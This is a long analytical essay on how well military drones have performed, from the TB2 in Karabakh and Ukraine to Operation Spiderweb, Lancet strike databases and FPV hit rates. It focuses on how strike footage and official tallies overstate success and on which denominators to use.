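Even a perfect count of drone kills in Karabakh would only show how drones performed against the Armenian air defences of 2020, most of which were old Soviet designs. The short-range systems had less range than the TB2's missiles, which could hit targets up to 8 km away. The longer-range systems filtered out small, slow objects to avoid false alarms from birds, so they couldn't detect the drones. If Hecht is right, this filtering is enough to explain why the radars in the videos turn uselessly, without the electronic warfare that Rubin proposes, though Turkish jamming may also have played a part.

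Hecht considers the Tor, a more modern Russian short-range missile vehicle, the only Armenian system that posed a real threat to the TB2. Armenia apparently had six, and Azerbaijan destroyed one late in the war. A drone watched it from a safe distance until the crew folded the antenna and drove into a garage, and then several loitering munitions hit it. This shows that drones can destroy a Tor, but the Azerbaijanis evidently didn't want to attack it while it was switched on.

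Other conditions helped. Rubin mentions fair weather for most of the campaign and the absence of Armenian fighter aircraft, which could have hunted the drones. Azerbaijan also flew old biplanes by remote control as decoys, so that Armenian batteries switched on their radars and gave away their positions.

The ground offered little cover, but it is less clear how much that mattered. Calcara and colleagues blame the Armenians for moving in large groups in the open by daylight and for neglecting camouflage. Hecht replies that better habits wouldn't have saved them on terrain without tall vegetation, and cites videos in which drones find vehicles under nets or in small woods. The videos can't settle the disagreement. They show that camouflage sometimes failed, but not how often, because a vehicle that hid successfully would never appear in one.

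Comparing how the same weapon performs against different opponents can show how far a result generalizes. Calcara and colleagues compared the use of drones in Libya, Syria and Karabakh, looking for three effects that a drone revolution should have had: drones getting through air defences, helping the weaker side, and making close combat unnecessary. They found none of these effects consistently in any of the three wars.

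Libya is their most convincing case because conditions changed while the drones stayed much the same. Between early 2019 and mid-2020, the UN-recognised government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones. Its opponents, under General Khalifa Haftar, had Russian-made Pantsir air defence vehicles, which at first nearly stopped the government's drone operations. In November 2019, Turkey sent the government missile batteries and a powerful jamming system. The jamming blinded Haftar's air defences, and the drones started striking again. In May 2020, Haftar's crews learned to switch off their radars and aim with cameras. They began shooting down Turkish drones again, but too late to change the outcome. In Syria, government forces with Russian short-range systems shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days in early 2020.

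In Karabakh, the TB2 faced old equipment and poorly prepared crews, and was rarely shot down. Calcara and colleagues conclude that drones are a "force multiplier" for an army that already has jammers, artillery and skilled people, but remain vulnerable without them.

This seems right about the TB2, but parts of the argument are weaker. A drone that was lost hasn't necessarily failed, since the TB2 was cheap and an air force might happily trade one for an air defence vehicle. The fact that the stronger side had more drones also doesn't show that drones do little for a weak one. The relevant comparison is between Azerbaijan with drones and Azerbaijan without them. Calcara and colleagues also admit that their evidence comes largely from news and open-source reports that may be biased or embellished, and they studied mainly aircraft in the TB2's class, so their cases don't support a claim as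 broad as their title.

Hecht agrees that drones didn't win the war alone but argues that Azerbaijan could not have had the same success without them. The failed ground attacks of the first days give this some support. Hecht also thinks that a first-rate crewed air force would have done at least as well. Azerbaijan had no such air force and couldn't afford one, so for a country in its position the drones were a radical improvement, even if American or Israeli jets could have done everything the drones did.

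Oryx argued the opposite. Its list of TB2 kills covers 884 pieces of equipment across several wars, each with some kind of image or footage, and includes 48 surface-to-air missile systems. Oryx writes in the introduction that the TB2 had beaten many of the integrated air defences that a modern state might field, and that without it Karabakh would probably still be in Armenian hands. The list is excellent evidence that the TB2 can destroy modern air defence vehicles. But it doesn't record sorties or failed strikes, so it can't show how often the TB2 would succeed or how many drones would be lost.

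### The TB2 in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these views by putting the TB2 up against a much stronger opponent. At first the drone did better than the sceptics might have expected. NV's *Ukraine's Bayraktar drones make battlefield comeback* (2025) describes it as exceptionally effective against the tightly packed Russian columns north of Kyiv. Ukrainian TB2s also attacked ships and positions around Snake Island in the Black Sea, and a song about the drone went viral.

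Ukraine was much more selective than Azerbaijan about which strikes it published, at least at first. Shephard Media's *TB2 enrages Russia and reiterates its value to Ukraine* reported that the military was leaking only a few successful strikes, to keep its operations secret. By October 2023, Oryx's confirmed total for Ukraine's TB2 drones included five tanks and more than a dozen surface-to-air missile systems. Drones destroyed far more tanks in Karabakh, but some of the difference must come from how little Ukraine released.

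The TB2's success in Ukraine was short-lived. Russia pulled back from the north, concentrated in the east and south, and set up proper air defences and jamming there. Oryx eventually counted at least 26 TB2s lost. The War Zone's *Ukraine's TB-2 Bayraktar Drones Are Striking Russian Forces Again* (2025) dates that count to March 2022. That looks too early, because Defense Mirror's *Bayraktar Drones "Completely Eliminated" in Ukraine* mentions unconfirmed reports of an 18th loss in what appears to be February 2023. The number of TB2s Ukraine received isn't public, so we can't calculate a loss rate.

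A report by the British think tank RUSI found that Ukraine lost as much as 90% of its drones in the first months of the war with Russia, according to Aviation Week's *Ukrainian Conflict Holds Lessons On Dispersal, Munitions*. A fixed-wing drone survived about six flights on average. These figures include much smaller and cheaper aircraft, so the TB2 may have done better or worse.

By 2023 Ukraine had largely stopped using the TB2 for attacks. A Ukrainian intelligence colonel said in *Are the once-vaunted Bayraktar drones losing their shine in Ukraine* (Defense News, 2023) that it was "hard to find situations where to use them". The last flight the colonel had observed took 30 minutes, while the aircraft's advertised endurance was 27 hours.

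The head of Baykar, which makes the TB2, replied that a lack of videos didn't prove the drones weren't flying. He said Ukraine was using them every day to track targets, and that this could be as valuable as attacking them. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right about the inference. Company logs that Defense News saw showed frequent reconnaissance flights, so the lack of strike videos didn't mean that Ukraine had no TB2s left.

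The TB2 later returned to strike missions in places where Russian air defences had weakened. In the summer of 2025 Ukraine published several TB2 attacks on small Russian boats along the Kherson coast. The War Zone credits a long Ukrainian campaign against radars and missile batteries in Crimea and Kherson with making them possible. In June 2026 the Ukrainian navy released footage of a strike on what were probably unmanned boats in the Black Sea. The Aviationist's *Ukraine's Bayraktar TB-2 Breaks Hiatus* (2026) notes that the display in the footage looks like a TB2's but that the military didn't name the drone. A handful of clips over a year doesn't amount to a comeback, and all of them come from the coast.

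### How the early forecasts turned out

In June 2021, Stein forecast that the TB2 would not survive against a modern opponent. The forecast held up well, except in the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the drone succeeded before Russian air defences were ready. It failed once those defences were in place and succeeded again where Ukraine had damaged them. This sequence is better evidence for Stein's explanation than the losses alone would have been. Calcara and colleagues' warning that drones like these couldn't make up for conventional inferiority also held for the TB2.

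Oryx's larger claim did badly in Ukraine. The TB2 destroyed Russian air defence vehicles there, as the kill list suggested it would, but it couldn't keep operating near working ones. The list correctly showed that the drone could destroy such vehicles, but it was a poor guide to how often.

Rubin's verdict that drones had won the war from the air was too strong, but the prediction that unmanned systems and electronic warfare would dominate future battlefields looks much better after several years in which small FPV drones and jamming have shaped the fighting in Ukraine. Hecht was more careful with the Karabakh numbers but expected armies to solve the technical problem of stopping small drones "fairly easily", which they haven't done. Sceptics who were right about the TB2 could still be wrong to extend their doubts to every kind of drone.

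Plakoudas and Sofitis note in the *RUSI Journal* (2023) that the TB2 was less successful in Ukraine than people had expected, yet Baykar had its best sales ever in 2022. The drone's fame and the Turkish government's political support must explain part of this. But many customers were never going to fight Russia. Péria-Peigné counts about a dozen African states among them, and says that Togo wanted the drone to watch its borders. The Karabakh footage may have been a fair enough guide to how well the drone would do that job.

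## Checking what strike footage shows

The estimates for Karabakh relied on the assumption that every picture in Oryx's collection was labelled correctly and showed a real piece of equipment that had been destroyed once. Soldiers call checking this "damage assessment". An analyst has to decide whether an attack missed, hit, damaged or destroyed its target, and a video of the attack often isn't enough to tell.

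### From a clip to a result

A careful check of a single clip has five steps:

1. Establish the place and date.
2. Identify the target.
3. Rule out decoys and duplicates.
4. Look for a second view of the strike, or a later image of the same spot.
5. Class the result as missed, hit, damaged or destroyed.

The location of a strike is often the easiest thing to check, because an analyst can match runways, buildings and tree lines to satellite images. The date is harder, because old footage can circulate again as news of another strike, and sometimes only the weather or an earlier upload shows that the footage is old.

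Identifying the target includes working out its condition. In January 2026 Russia released a video of drones hitting two Ukrainian Su-27 fighters at Myrhorod. Info EDUARD, a magazine for builders of model aircraft, noticed old camouflage and missing exhaust nozzles, and concluded that the jets had no engines and had probably been used for spare parts. Ukraine therefore lost very little in the strike, even though the hits were real.

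That same month, a Russian drone struck what some observers took for an F-16 at Kanatove. Newdick (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video* that it was a decoy or a training airframe, as even the Russian drone unit Rubicon acknowledged. Such a strike counts as a success when measuring how well the drone reaches an aircraft on the ground, but as a wasted drone when measuring Ukrainian losses.

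Duplicates arise when two drones film one strike or when a publisher reuses its material. In January 2026, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) released a compilation of attacks on 15 Russian aircraft, and Newdick thought the SBU had claimed most or all of them before. If so, adding all 15 to a running total would count most or all of them twice. Captured equipment can also be counted twice, once when it is captured and again when its captor loses it. In its list of Ukrainian losses, Oryx (2022) enters such a vehicle only once, under its original owner.

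The last two steps are difficult because an FPV drone's video normally ends at impact. The target is still intact in the final frame, whether the warhead then destroys it or fails to detonate. The video can therefore show that the drone hit the target, but not what damage it did.

A second drone watching from above helps, but people can still disagree about what it filmed. In March 2024 Russia posted a video of a Lancet, a loitering munition, hitting a Ukrainian Archer howitzer. In *Drugi porażony Archer* (2024), the Polish magazine Altair noted that no secondary explosion followed, so the ammunition had probably not gone off and the gun might be repairable. But the article's caption said that the hit had most likely destroyed the gun.

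### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the SBU attacked Russian bomber bases with FPV drones that it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in wooden containers on trucks. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. The attack is a good test of damage assessment because the targets were large, stood in the open and appeared in satellite images from before and after.

Several groups assessed the results of Operation Spiderweb. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports an estimate from two American officials, and Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft* cites one from a senior NATO official. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) matches drone footage to individual aircraft in satellite images. The Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi combined images, footage and social media posts in *Operation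 Spider’s Web*. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) published its own figures on 4 June in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*.

| Who counted | Hit or damaged, including destroyed | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | "most" of them |
| NATO official, in Meduza | 40 | at least 10 to 13 |
| US officials, in Reuters | up to 20 | about 10 |
| Janes | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |
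| Militarnyi | no figure | 13 |

Apart from the SBU, everyone roughly agrees on the number destroyed. The counts of aircraft hit differ by a factor of two.

The Janes categories help to explain the gap between 41 and 12. Its analysts found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, so drones may have reached 22. The count from this evidence could be 12 or 22, depending on whether it includes only wrecks or all possible hits. The other 19 aircraft in Ukraine's claim are in dispute because the public images don't show drones reaching them. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* cites a separate count of the video footage by the Ukrainian group CyberBoroshno, which also found 22, with one further aircraft uncertain.

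The SBU may well have unreleased footage, and the NATO figure of 40 seems to support its claim. But the NATO official said the damaged aircraft included 15 Tu-95s, the large propeller-driven bombers that launch cruise missiles at Ukraine. The open-source project AviVector had counted six at Belaya and 11 at Olenya shortly before the attack, according to Meduza's *Ukraine says it destroyed dozens of Russian warplanes* (2025), and it counted three at a third base, Dyagilevo, the day after. If those counts are right, 15 damaged Tu-95s would be about three-quarters of those at the three bases. Janes found at most nine damaged. The NATO official may have had better intelligence or may have been passing on Ukraine's number. Nobody has proved or refuted the claim of 41 hits.

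### Disagreements over single aircraft

The smaller differences, among counts of 11 to 15 aircraft destroyed, arise partly because some people counted only bombers and others included an An-12 transport that burned at Olenya.

An image from 2 June showed burn marks on a Tu-95 at Belaya, but on 4 June the aircraft in its place looked undamaged. Militarnyi counted the bomber as destroyed, though it reported that the Russians had either replaced it or quickly repaired and cleaned it. The images don't establish that it was destroyed. If a ground crew repaired it within two days, it wasn't, and if the Russians replaced it, the images show only that it had been moved.

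One analyst's total of 15 also included an A-50 radar plane at Ivanovo. The SBU's video shows drones reaching two A-50s there, but The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) found no evidence that either was destroyed outright. It noted that the aircraft in the video had badly weathered radar domes and that at least one lacked a full set of engines. Russia stores inactive A-50s at that base.

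Early counts from video alone were much less reliable. Meduza quoted three analysts on the losses at Olenya. One counted two Tu-95s and an An-12 destroyed, and two more Tu-95s damaged. Another counted four Tu-95s destroyed, probably a fifth, and an An-22, a much bigger transport than the An-12. The third estimated that three or four bombers were lost. Radar satellite images later showed four wrecked Tu-95s and one An-12.

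Satellite images are also an imperfect check. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud, but in less detail than ordinary photographs. TWZ first concluded from radar images that the attack had destroyed or damaged at least four Tu-95s at Belaya, and then found the remains of three in sharper optical images. Russian crews lay tyres on aircraft wings to confuse incoming weapons, and some observers mistook the tyres for scorch marks. Russia was removing wreckage within days, so the evidence could be gone before a clearer image was taken.

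The drone footage shows more aircraft hit than the satellite images do. One reason, according to The Insider, is that damage such as a hole in a wing may be harder to see from orbit than a burnt-out bomber. Some drones may also have failed to detonate, or exploded without starting a fire. The satellite counts are therefore fairly good for aircraft destroyed and probably too low for aircraft damaged.

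The side under attack has the opposite motive. Russia's deputy foreign minister claimed that the aircraft were damaged but not destroyed and would be restored, according to Reuters' *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says* (2025). The images of charred remains rule out repair for about a dozen of them. A Washington Post satellite review, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also found far more damage at American bases after Iranian strikes than the United States had acknowledged, with at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed.

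The count of destroyed Russian bombers has hardly changed since. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) list seven Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s, a faster type of bomber, as destroyed. They cite Janes for the Tu-95s, so this is only partly independent confirmation. When discussing estimates of Russian forces, they warn that reports that keep citing one another can create an echo chamber.

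Ukraine published the number of drones, which strike videos normally lack. Twelve aircraft were destroyed with 117 drones, or about one aircraft for every ten drones. This ratio isn't a success rate per drone, because several drones may have attacked the same aircraft and it isn't clear how many of the 117 took off. Janes reports that the SBU also targeted a fifth base, Ukrainka, but that the munitions exploded on the way there. Even if most of the drones failed, the attack was very effective, because it took only about ten small drones to destroy each aircraft, and Russia can no longer build those aircraft.

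### How "hit" became "destroyed"

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) first claimed that more than 40 aircraft had been hit, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Reuters*. By the next day, Meduza was reporting that the SBU claimed to have destroyed more than 40. On 4 June the SBU wrote that it had hit 41 and that most were beyond repair. It also put Russia's "total losses" at 41. The same day, President Zelensky said that half, or about 20, were beyond repair. An official at Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council had said "at least 13".

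A week later, on 11 June according to RBC-Ukraine's *Inside operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU released another video. The state news agency Ukrinform's report, *SSU releases new footage of “Spider Web” operation*, refers to the destruction of 41 aircraft. The SBU's own later account, *June 1, 2025*, also says 41 aircraft were "destroyed". The figure was still 41, but it now referred to aircraft destroyed, and no public evidence had appeared that could justify the change.

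Percentages can hide the same problem. Janes reported an early SBU announcement that the attack had struck 34% of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. OSW, a Polish think tank, put the loss at nearly 10% of the bomber force's strike potential, based on 12 bombers destroyed or damaged. If the 34% refers to Ukraine's count of 41 aircraft, both figures imply a fleet of about 120, so they differ almost entirely because of what each source counted as a loss. Ukraine's 41 also included transports, tankers and radar planes, which don't carry cruise missiles.

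The SBU's compilation from January 2026 also showed less than the SBU claimed. Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU hits 15 Russian aircraft at five enemy airfields over in 2025* (2026) reports 15 aircraft hit in its headline, but quotes the SBU as saying that Russia will no longer be able to fly them. Newdick could make out one transport apparently beyond repair and one attack jet with a damaged tail. The rest may also be wrecks, but the videos aren't enough to tell.

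### Counting Lancet strikes

The Lancet offers a much larger set of cases. Operators normally launch it once a reconnaissance drone has found a target, and it carries its own camera. Russian units have posted footage of its strikes since July 2022, and the website LostArmour keeps a database of them. Shephard's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* describes LostArmour as a pro-Russian outlet that has tracked losses since 2015.

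By January 2025 the database held 2,806 uses, according to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases*. LostArmour classed 738 targets as destroyed and 1,444 as damaged, a total of 2,182 hits. Another 417 uses had no recorded confirmation of the result. The remaining 207 were presumably misses.

The success rate depends on what one does with the 417:

| Treatment of unconfirmed uses | Hit | Destroyed |
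|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 78% | 26% |
| Leave them out | 91% | 31% |
| Count them all as targets destroyed | 93% | 41% |

LostArmour deserves credit for counting unconfirmed uses as misses in its headline figure of 78%. Leaving them out would be right if the observing drone lost its picture at random. If units tend not to show the aftermath when there is little to see, the lower figures are closer to the truth. The choice between "hit" and "destroyed" matters more than how unconfirmed uses are counted, because the Lancet destroyed its target in only about a quarter of recorded uses. Its warhead weighs at most 5 kg, and "damaged" could cover anything from a burst tyre to a gun that needs months of repair.

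Oryx kept a separate list of strikes by the Lancet and the Kub, an older Russian loitering munition, up to early March 2023. It records 113 hits on Ukrainian equipment, 41 misses and six hits on decoys. Russia had uploaded the misses and the obvious decoys itself, so it filtered its footage less strictly than one might expect. Oryx labelled equipment "struck" if a munition had reached it but probably not seriously damaged it.

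The entries add up to 69 targets destroyed, 35 damaged and nine struck. The nine struck targets are all tanks. The munitions destroyed only two of the 11 tanks they hit, but 14 of the 24 towed howitzers. If Russian crews stopped attacking tanks and concentrated on howitzers, the share of targets destroyed would rise even if the weapon had not improved.

Oryx's list classes 61% of hits as destroyed, compared with 34% in LostArmour's. It's odd that LostArmour, the pro-Russian site, has the lower share. The mix of targets may have changed after March 2023, or the two sites may distinguish damaged from destroyed differently.

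For the Lancet alone, Oryx's entries show 110 hits and 33 misses, a hit rate of 77%. LostArmour's rate is 78%, but that includes unconfirmed results in the total, and Oryx's list has no such category. Without them, LostArmour's rate is 91%. The gap may exist because the Lancet improved, because Russian units became less willing to post misses, or because LostArmour files as unconfirmed some cases that Oryx would have called misses. Oryx stopped counting misses after March 2023, so its later records can't be used to test these explanations. Both sites also rely on footage that Russia chose to release, so agreement between them would mainly show that they had labelled it consistently.

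### Recorded uses and actual launches

ZALA, the Lancet's manufacturer, is careful in describing what the database contains. The headline of its article *2,000 Lancets have been used by the Russian Army* refers to Lancets used, but the text refers to "openly published episodes" of combat use. If jamming sends a Lancet off course, or it never finds its target, there will often be nothing worth posting.

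The odds formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. A published hit rate of 78% means odds of about 3.5 to 1. If Russian units were five times as likely to publish a hit as a failure, the true odds would be 0.7 to 1, or a hit rate of 41%. If they were 20 times as likely, the true hit rate would be 15%. Both factors are invented, and the correct one could be lower than either, given that Russia did publish some misses.

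Trends in the database are just as hard to interpret. By ZALA's dates, it grew by 500 uses between late April and the end of June 2024, or about 230 a month. Over the following half-year or so, it grew by only about 120 a month. Russia may have launched fewer Lancets, which would suggest a supply problem or a change of tactics. More of them may have failed before reaching a target, which would suggest a success for Ukrainian defences. Or units may have posted less footage, which would have no bearing on the weapon's performance.

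Better checking can't show which of these explanations is right. If analysts found a later image for each of the 417 unconfirmed uses and labelled all 2,806 uses perfectly, they would have an exact hit rate for published uses, somewhere between 78% and 93%. They would know no more than they do now about the launches that Russia never published.

Launches missing from the footage have to be counted from another record, and sometimes the defender has one. In razomua.media's *40 "Lancets" over Kyiv*, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister describes a mass launch of about 40 Lancets towards the capital, of which only a few arrived, causing no significant damage. His count includes the Lancets that never arrived. If Russia had published only the arrivals, a database of its footage would have shown a handful of uses and perhaps a respectable hit rate. However, the adviser had his own reasons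 to stress the failures, and a long flight to a defended capital is much harder than hitting a howitzer near the front.

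## Finding the failed missions behind the drone videos in Ukraine

Several records now give a fuller picture of small drones in Ukraine than the published videos do. One pilot kept notes on his team's missions, researchers have studied units at the front, and a government programme counts filmed hits and rewards them with new drones. These records give very different success rates, mostly because their denominators differ.

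### One team's missions

Some of the most useful numbers come from Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, volunteered for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in a heavily contested part of Donbas. He counted a sortie as a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, struck it and exploded. By that standard 43% of sorties succeeded, but other ways of counting give quite different rates:

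| What counts as a success | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The drone strikes the target | Sorties | about 53% |
| It strikes the target and explodes | Sorties | 43% |
| It strikes the target and explodes | Drones supplied | 32% or somewhat more |
| It strikes the target and explodes | Strikes that commanders requested | 20–30% |
| It makes a precision strike that no other weapon could have made | Missions | under 10% |

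Jajcay gives the 43% and the last two rows, and the others follow from his figures. In about 10% of sorties, the drone struck the target but its warhead didn't detonate. These duds made up nearly a fifth of the sorties that ended at the target, and on video they would look like successes.

About a quarter of the drones also had a fault that stopped them taking off. If the team had fixed none of these, only 32% of the drones it received would have produced a hit. It did fix some, so the true figure was a little higher.

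The rate per request includes missions that the team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. For the rate to drop from 43% per sortie to between 20% and 30% per request, the team must have declined between 30% and 53% of requests. The rate per request is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a request leads to a hit, while the rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot comparing two radio receivers.

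The single-digit figure doesn't show how often FPVs fail at strikes that only an FPV could make, because Jajcay doesn't say how many such strikes the team attempted. Most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit, so they couldn't count as such strikes even when they succeeded. Jajcay thinks commanders used FPVs this way because they had them and weren't paying for them. The figure does show that the spectacular videos, such as a drone flying through the open hatch of a moving vehicle, are a poor guide to what this team usually did.

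Enemy jamming brought down 31% of sorties. The team lost about 3% to jamming by its own side that nobody had warned it about, and at least 3% to interference from other drones on the same frequency. Together with the duds and the hits, these losses account for about 90% of sorties. The remaining tenth must include dead batteries, signals blocked by hills and buildings, and crashes into trees and power lines. Some losses to jamming were avoidable, because commanders occasionally insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on.

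Jajcay doesn't say how many sorties his records cover. With 100 sorties, chance alone could easily have moved the hit rate by ten percentage points either way, and with 500, by about four. His team flew only radio-controlled drones with analogue signals, in one sector. He was also disillusioned by the time he wrote, and a volunteer from a more successful team might never have written a sceptical essay. But his records include failures as well as successes, unlike the videos.

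Jajcay is less convincing on cost. He concludes that mortars are usually cheaper because a sortie used about $500 of materials, while a mortar shell costs less than $100. But at a hit rate of 43%, the FPV costs about $1,160 per hit, so a mortar firing $100 shells would be cheaper only if it needed fewer than about twelve per hit. It may need fewer, especially against a stationary target, but Jajcay has no count of mortar shells that missed. Mortars do have the advantage of working in bad weather and under jamming, and a good crew can hit a target within five minutes of a request, compared with about 15 for his team in ideal conditions.

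### How drones that usually miss can do most of the damage

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds give a broader estimate in RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025). They report that 60% to 80% of FPV drones miss their targets and that most hits on armoured vehicles fail to destroy them. Jajcay's team hit 43% of the time, slightly above the 20% to 40% hit rate this implies. Yet Watling and Reynolds find that tactical drones cause 60% to 70% of Russian equipment losses.

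There is no contradiction, because the damage a weapon does depends on how many an army can use as well as on how often each one works. Suppose that an army uses 1,000 FPVs and 50 guided missiles against vehicles:

| Weapon | Number used | Hits | Vehicles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone (25% hit, 30% of hits destroy) | 1,000 | 250 | 75 |
| Guided missile (80% hit, 90% of hits destroy) | 50 | 40 | 36 |

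These numbers are invented, but they show how the results can fit together. The missile is almost ten times as likely to destroy its target, and the drones still account for 68% of the losses. (The real figure of 60% to 70% also covers drones that drop bombs and fly home, so FPVs alone must have a smaller share.)

Sending more drones helps against a single target too. If each drone had an independent 43% chance of a hit, six would have a 97% chance of at least one hit. Failures aren't independent, though, because a jammer that stops one drone will probably stop the next. As an extreme case, suppose that jamming makes 31% of targets impossible to hit and has no effect on the rest. Six drones then have only a 69% chance of a hit, and sending 60 would hardly improve it. A team facing an active jammer needs a different kind of drone or a different weapon.

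Disabling armour can take many more hits. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that suitably modified vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. One Ukrainian platoon had been using four captured Russian tanks for over a year, although drones and other weapons hit them between two and 12 times per operation. At a hit rate of 20% to 40%, landing 10 to 15 hits takes between 25 and 75 drones. Most of those drones would fail to hit, but at $500 each even 75 cost less than $40,000, far less than a tank.

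Some drones that hit nothing still serve their purpose. The Ukrainian assault units that Watling studied keep FPVs over a position before an attack so that the defenders don't dare to move. Many of these drones never have a target, so they would count as failures in a simple hit rate.

The threat of drones also changes what the enemy does, and strike videos don't show the tanks that commanders keep out of range. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks operating within 70 km of the front, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Russia's earlier tank losses and its switch to infiltration by small groups of infantry must explain part of the fall, but drones are surely a major reason for that switch.

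Long-range drones follow the same pattern, with a lower success rate. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* takes that estimate from a RUSI study. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine flew about 30,000 long-range strike sorties in 2025. If one in ten reached its target, that would be about 3,000. By mid-2026 Ukrainian officials and analysts estimated that drone strikes had put about a third of Russia's oil refining capacity out of action. They have an interest in a high figure, but a force can do serious damage even when nine out of ten of its drones fail.

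### Dividing the official totals

Ukraine now publishes far larger totals than any outside group could compile. In *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025. Nearly 240,000 of these killed or critically wounded Russian personnel, while 62,000 were on light vehicles, 29,000 on heavy vehicles and 32,000 on drones. These four categories add up to about 363,000, so the announcement doesn't describe the targets of more than half the hits.

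The ministry didn't publish the number of misses, but there are several estimates of how many drones Ukraine used or built. Fabian's figure of 9,000 drones a day comes to 3.3 million a year. Molloy estimates that Ukraine used more than 200,000 a month and built 4.5 million FPVs over the year.

| Denominator for 2025 | Number of drones | Recorded hits as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 drones used a day | 3.3 million | 25% |
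| 200,000 drones used a month | 2.4 million | 34% |
| All FPVs built | 4.5 million | 18% |

The first two rows are consistent, since 9,000 a day is about 270,000 a month and Molloy's figure is a minimum. But Molloy's figure for 2024, about 10,000 a month, is hard to believe, because President Zelensky said Ukraine built over 2 million FPVs that year. The estimate for 2025 may be sounder, but it is weak evidence on its own.

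The result of about 25% is within the 20% to 40% implied by the RUSI range, but this is only a rough check. The hits include those made by reusable bombers, which can score a hit every night for weeks while adding at most one lost drone to the denominator. Kofman told Defense One in 2024 that large bombers were among Ukraine's most effective attack drones relative to the number lost, and by the programme's own data the most effective strike system of 2025 was the Vampire, a heavy bomber. If reusable drones made a third of the recorded hits, and FPVs made up nearly all of the 9,000 drones a day, the FPV hit rate would be about 17%.

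Other errors push the estimate in the opposite direction. If the 9,000 includes reconnaissance and supply flights, the denominator is too large for a strike rate. Some units didn't take part in the programme for the whole year, and some real hits must have lacked good enough video. Nobody has published the data needed to work out how far these errors cancel out.

The rise in 2026 is harder still to interpret. The ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) gives about 105,800 hits for January and 200,218 for June, and the total passed a million in mid-July. If a quarter of the drones were still hitting, Ukraine would have needed about 800,000 of them in June. Molloy reports that manufacturers could double their output in 2026 if they got the money, which would mean about 750,000 FPVs a month. Production alone could therefore explain most of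 the increase, but only if it doubled and units used nearly every drone they received.

A wider definition of a hit probably explains some of the increase. The ministry's figures imply that drones killed or seriously wounded about 20,000 Russian personnel a month in 2025 and 30,000 a month in the first half of 2026. Recorded hits of all kinds rose much faster, from about 68,000 a month to 154,000, so personnel fell from 29% of hits to 19%. During this period the programme was adding new kinds of target, and Ukraine was building many more interceptor drones, which destroy other drones. The doubling between January and June is good evidence that Ukrainian drones were doing more, but not that each drone had become twice as good.

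### What the points leave out

These totals come from the points scheme, the Army of Drones Bonus. Crews upload their footage to Delta, the military's battlefield software, and government staff check it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos, such as one from the attacking drone and one from a drone watching overhead. This standard is much higher than the one for a clip on Telegram, but the programme still records only hits.

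The points on offer influence what crews attack. Officials told Janes that crews earn, for example, 12 points for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. The Independent reports that a casualty had previously earned six. A crew with a choice of targets would have had good reason to switch to infantry when the reward doubled, so the number of casualties could rise without any improvement in the drones. The head of the agency that runs the scheme told the Post that the reward was changed because Russia had pulled its equipment back and was relying on small groups of infantry. This shift in Russian tactics would have increased the share of infantry among the targets even without the higher reward.

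Crews can also earn points without adding much military value. A soldier quoted in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* complained that units spent too much time trying to claim one another's hits, or deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. Two videos can prove that a drone hit a vehicle, but not that the vehicle was still worth hitting. Jajcay attributes his own team's many second strikes to how commanders chose to use FPVs, so points may not be the only reason. Some second strikes are also worthwhile because they can stop the enemy from recovering a vehicle.

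Ukrainian analysts told Watling that their drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as the public claims suggested. Many hits only damaged guns, which the Russians later recovered and repaired. The same discount would be too large for trucks or infantry, because a small warhead can destroy or disable them much more easily.

The totals also depend on how many units take part. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) says that 400 units were competing, up from 95 in August. But the New Voice of Ukraine says that more than 420 units, covering 90% of Ukraine's drone forces, had joined by mid-2025. They may be counting different things, perhaps active competitors and registered units. If the Guardian's numbers are the relevant ones, the 2025 total leaves out many hits from early in the year, and some of the growth since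 then comes only from better reporting.

The points do show how much units differ. In one month for which Janes saw data, a single special operations centre of the Security Service of Ukraine earned 101,074 of the 914,101 points awarded. With about 400 units taking part, the average would have been under 2,300. The centre is presumably much larger than most other units, so its total, about 44 times the average, overstates how much better its crews were. Even so, with differences this large, it would be surprising if Jajcay's team were typical.

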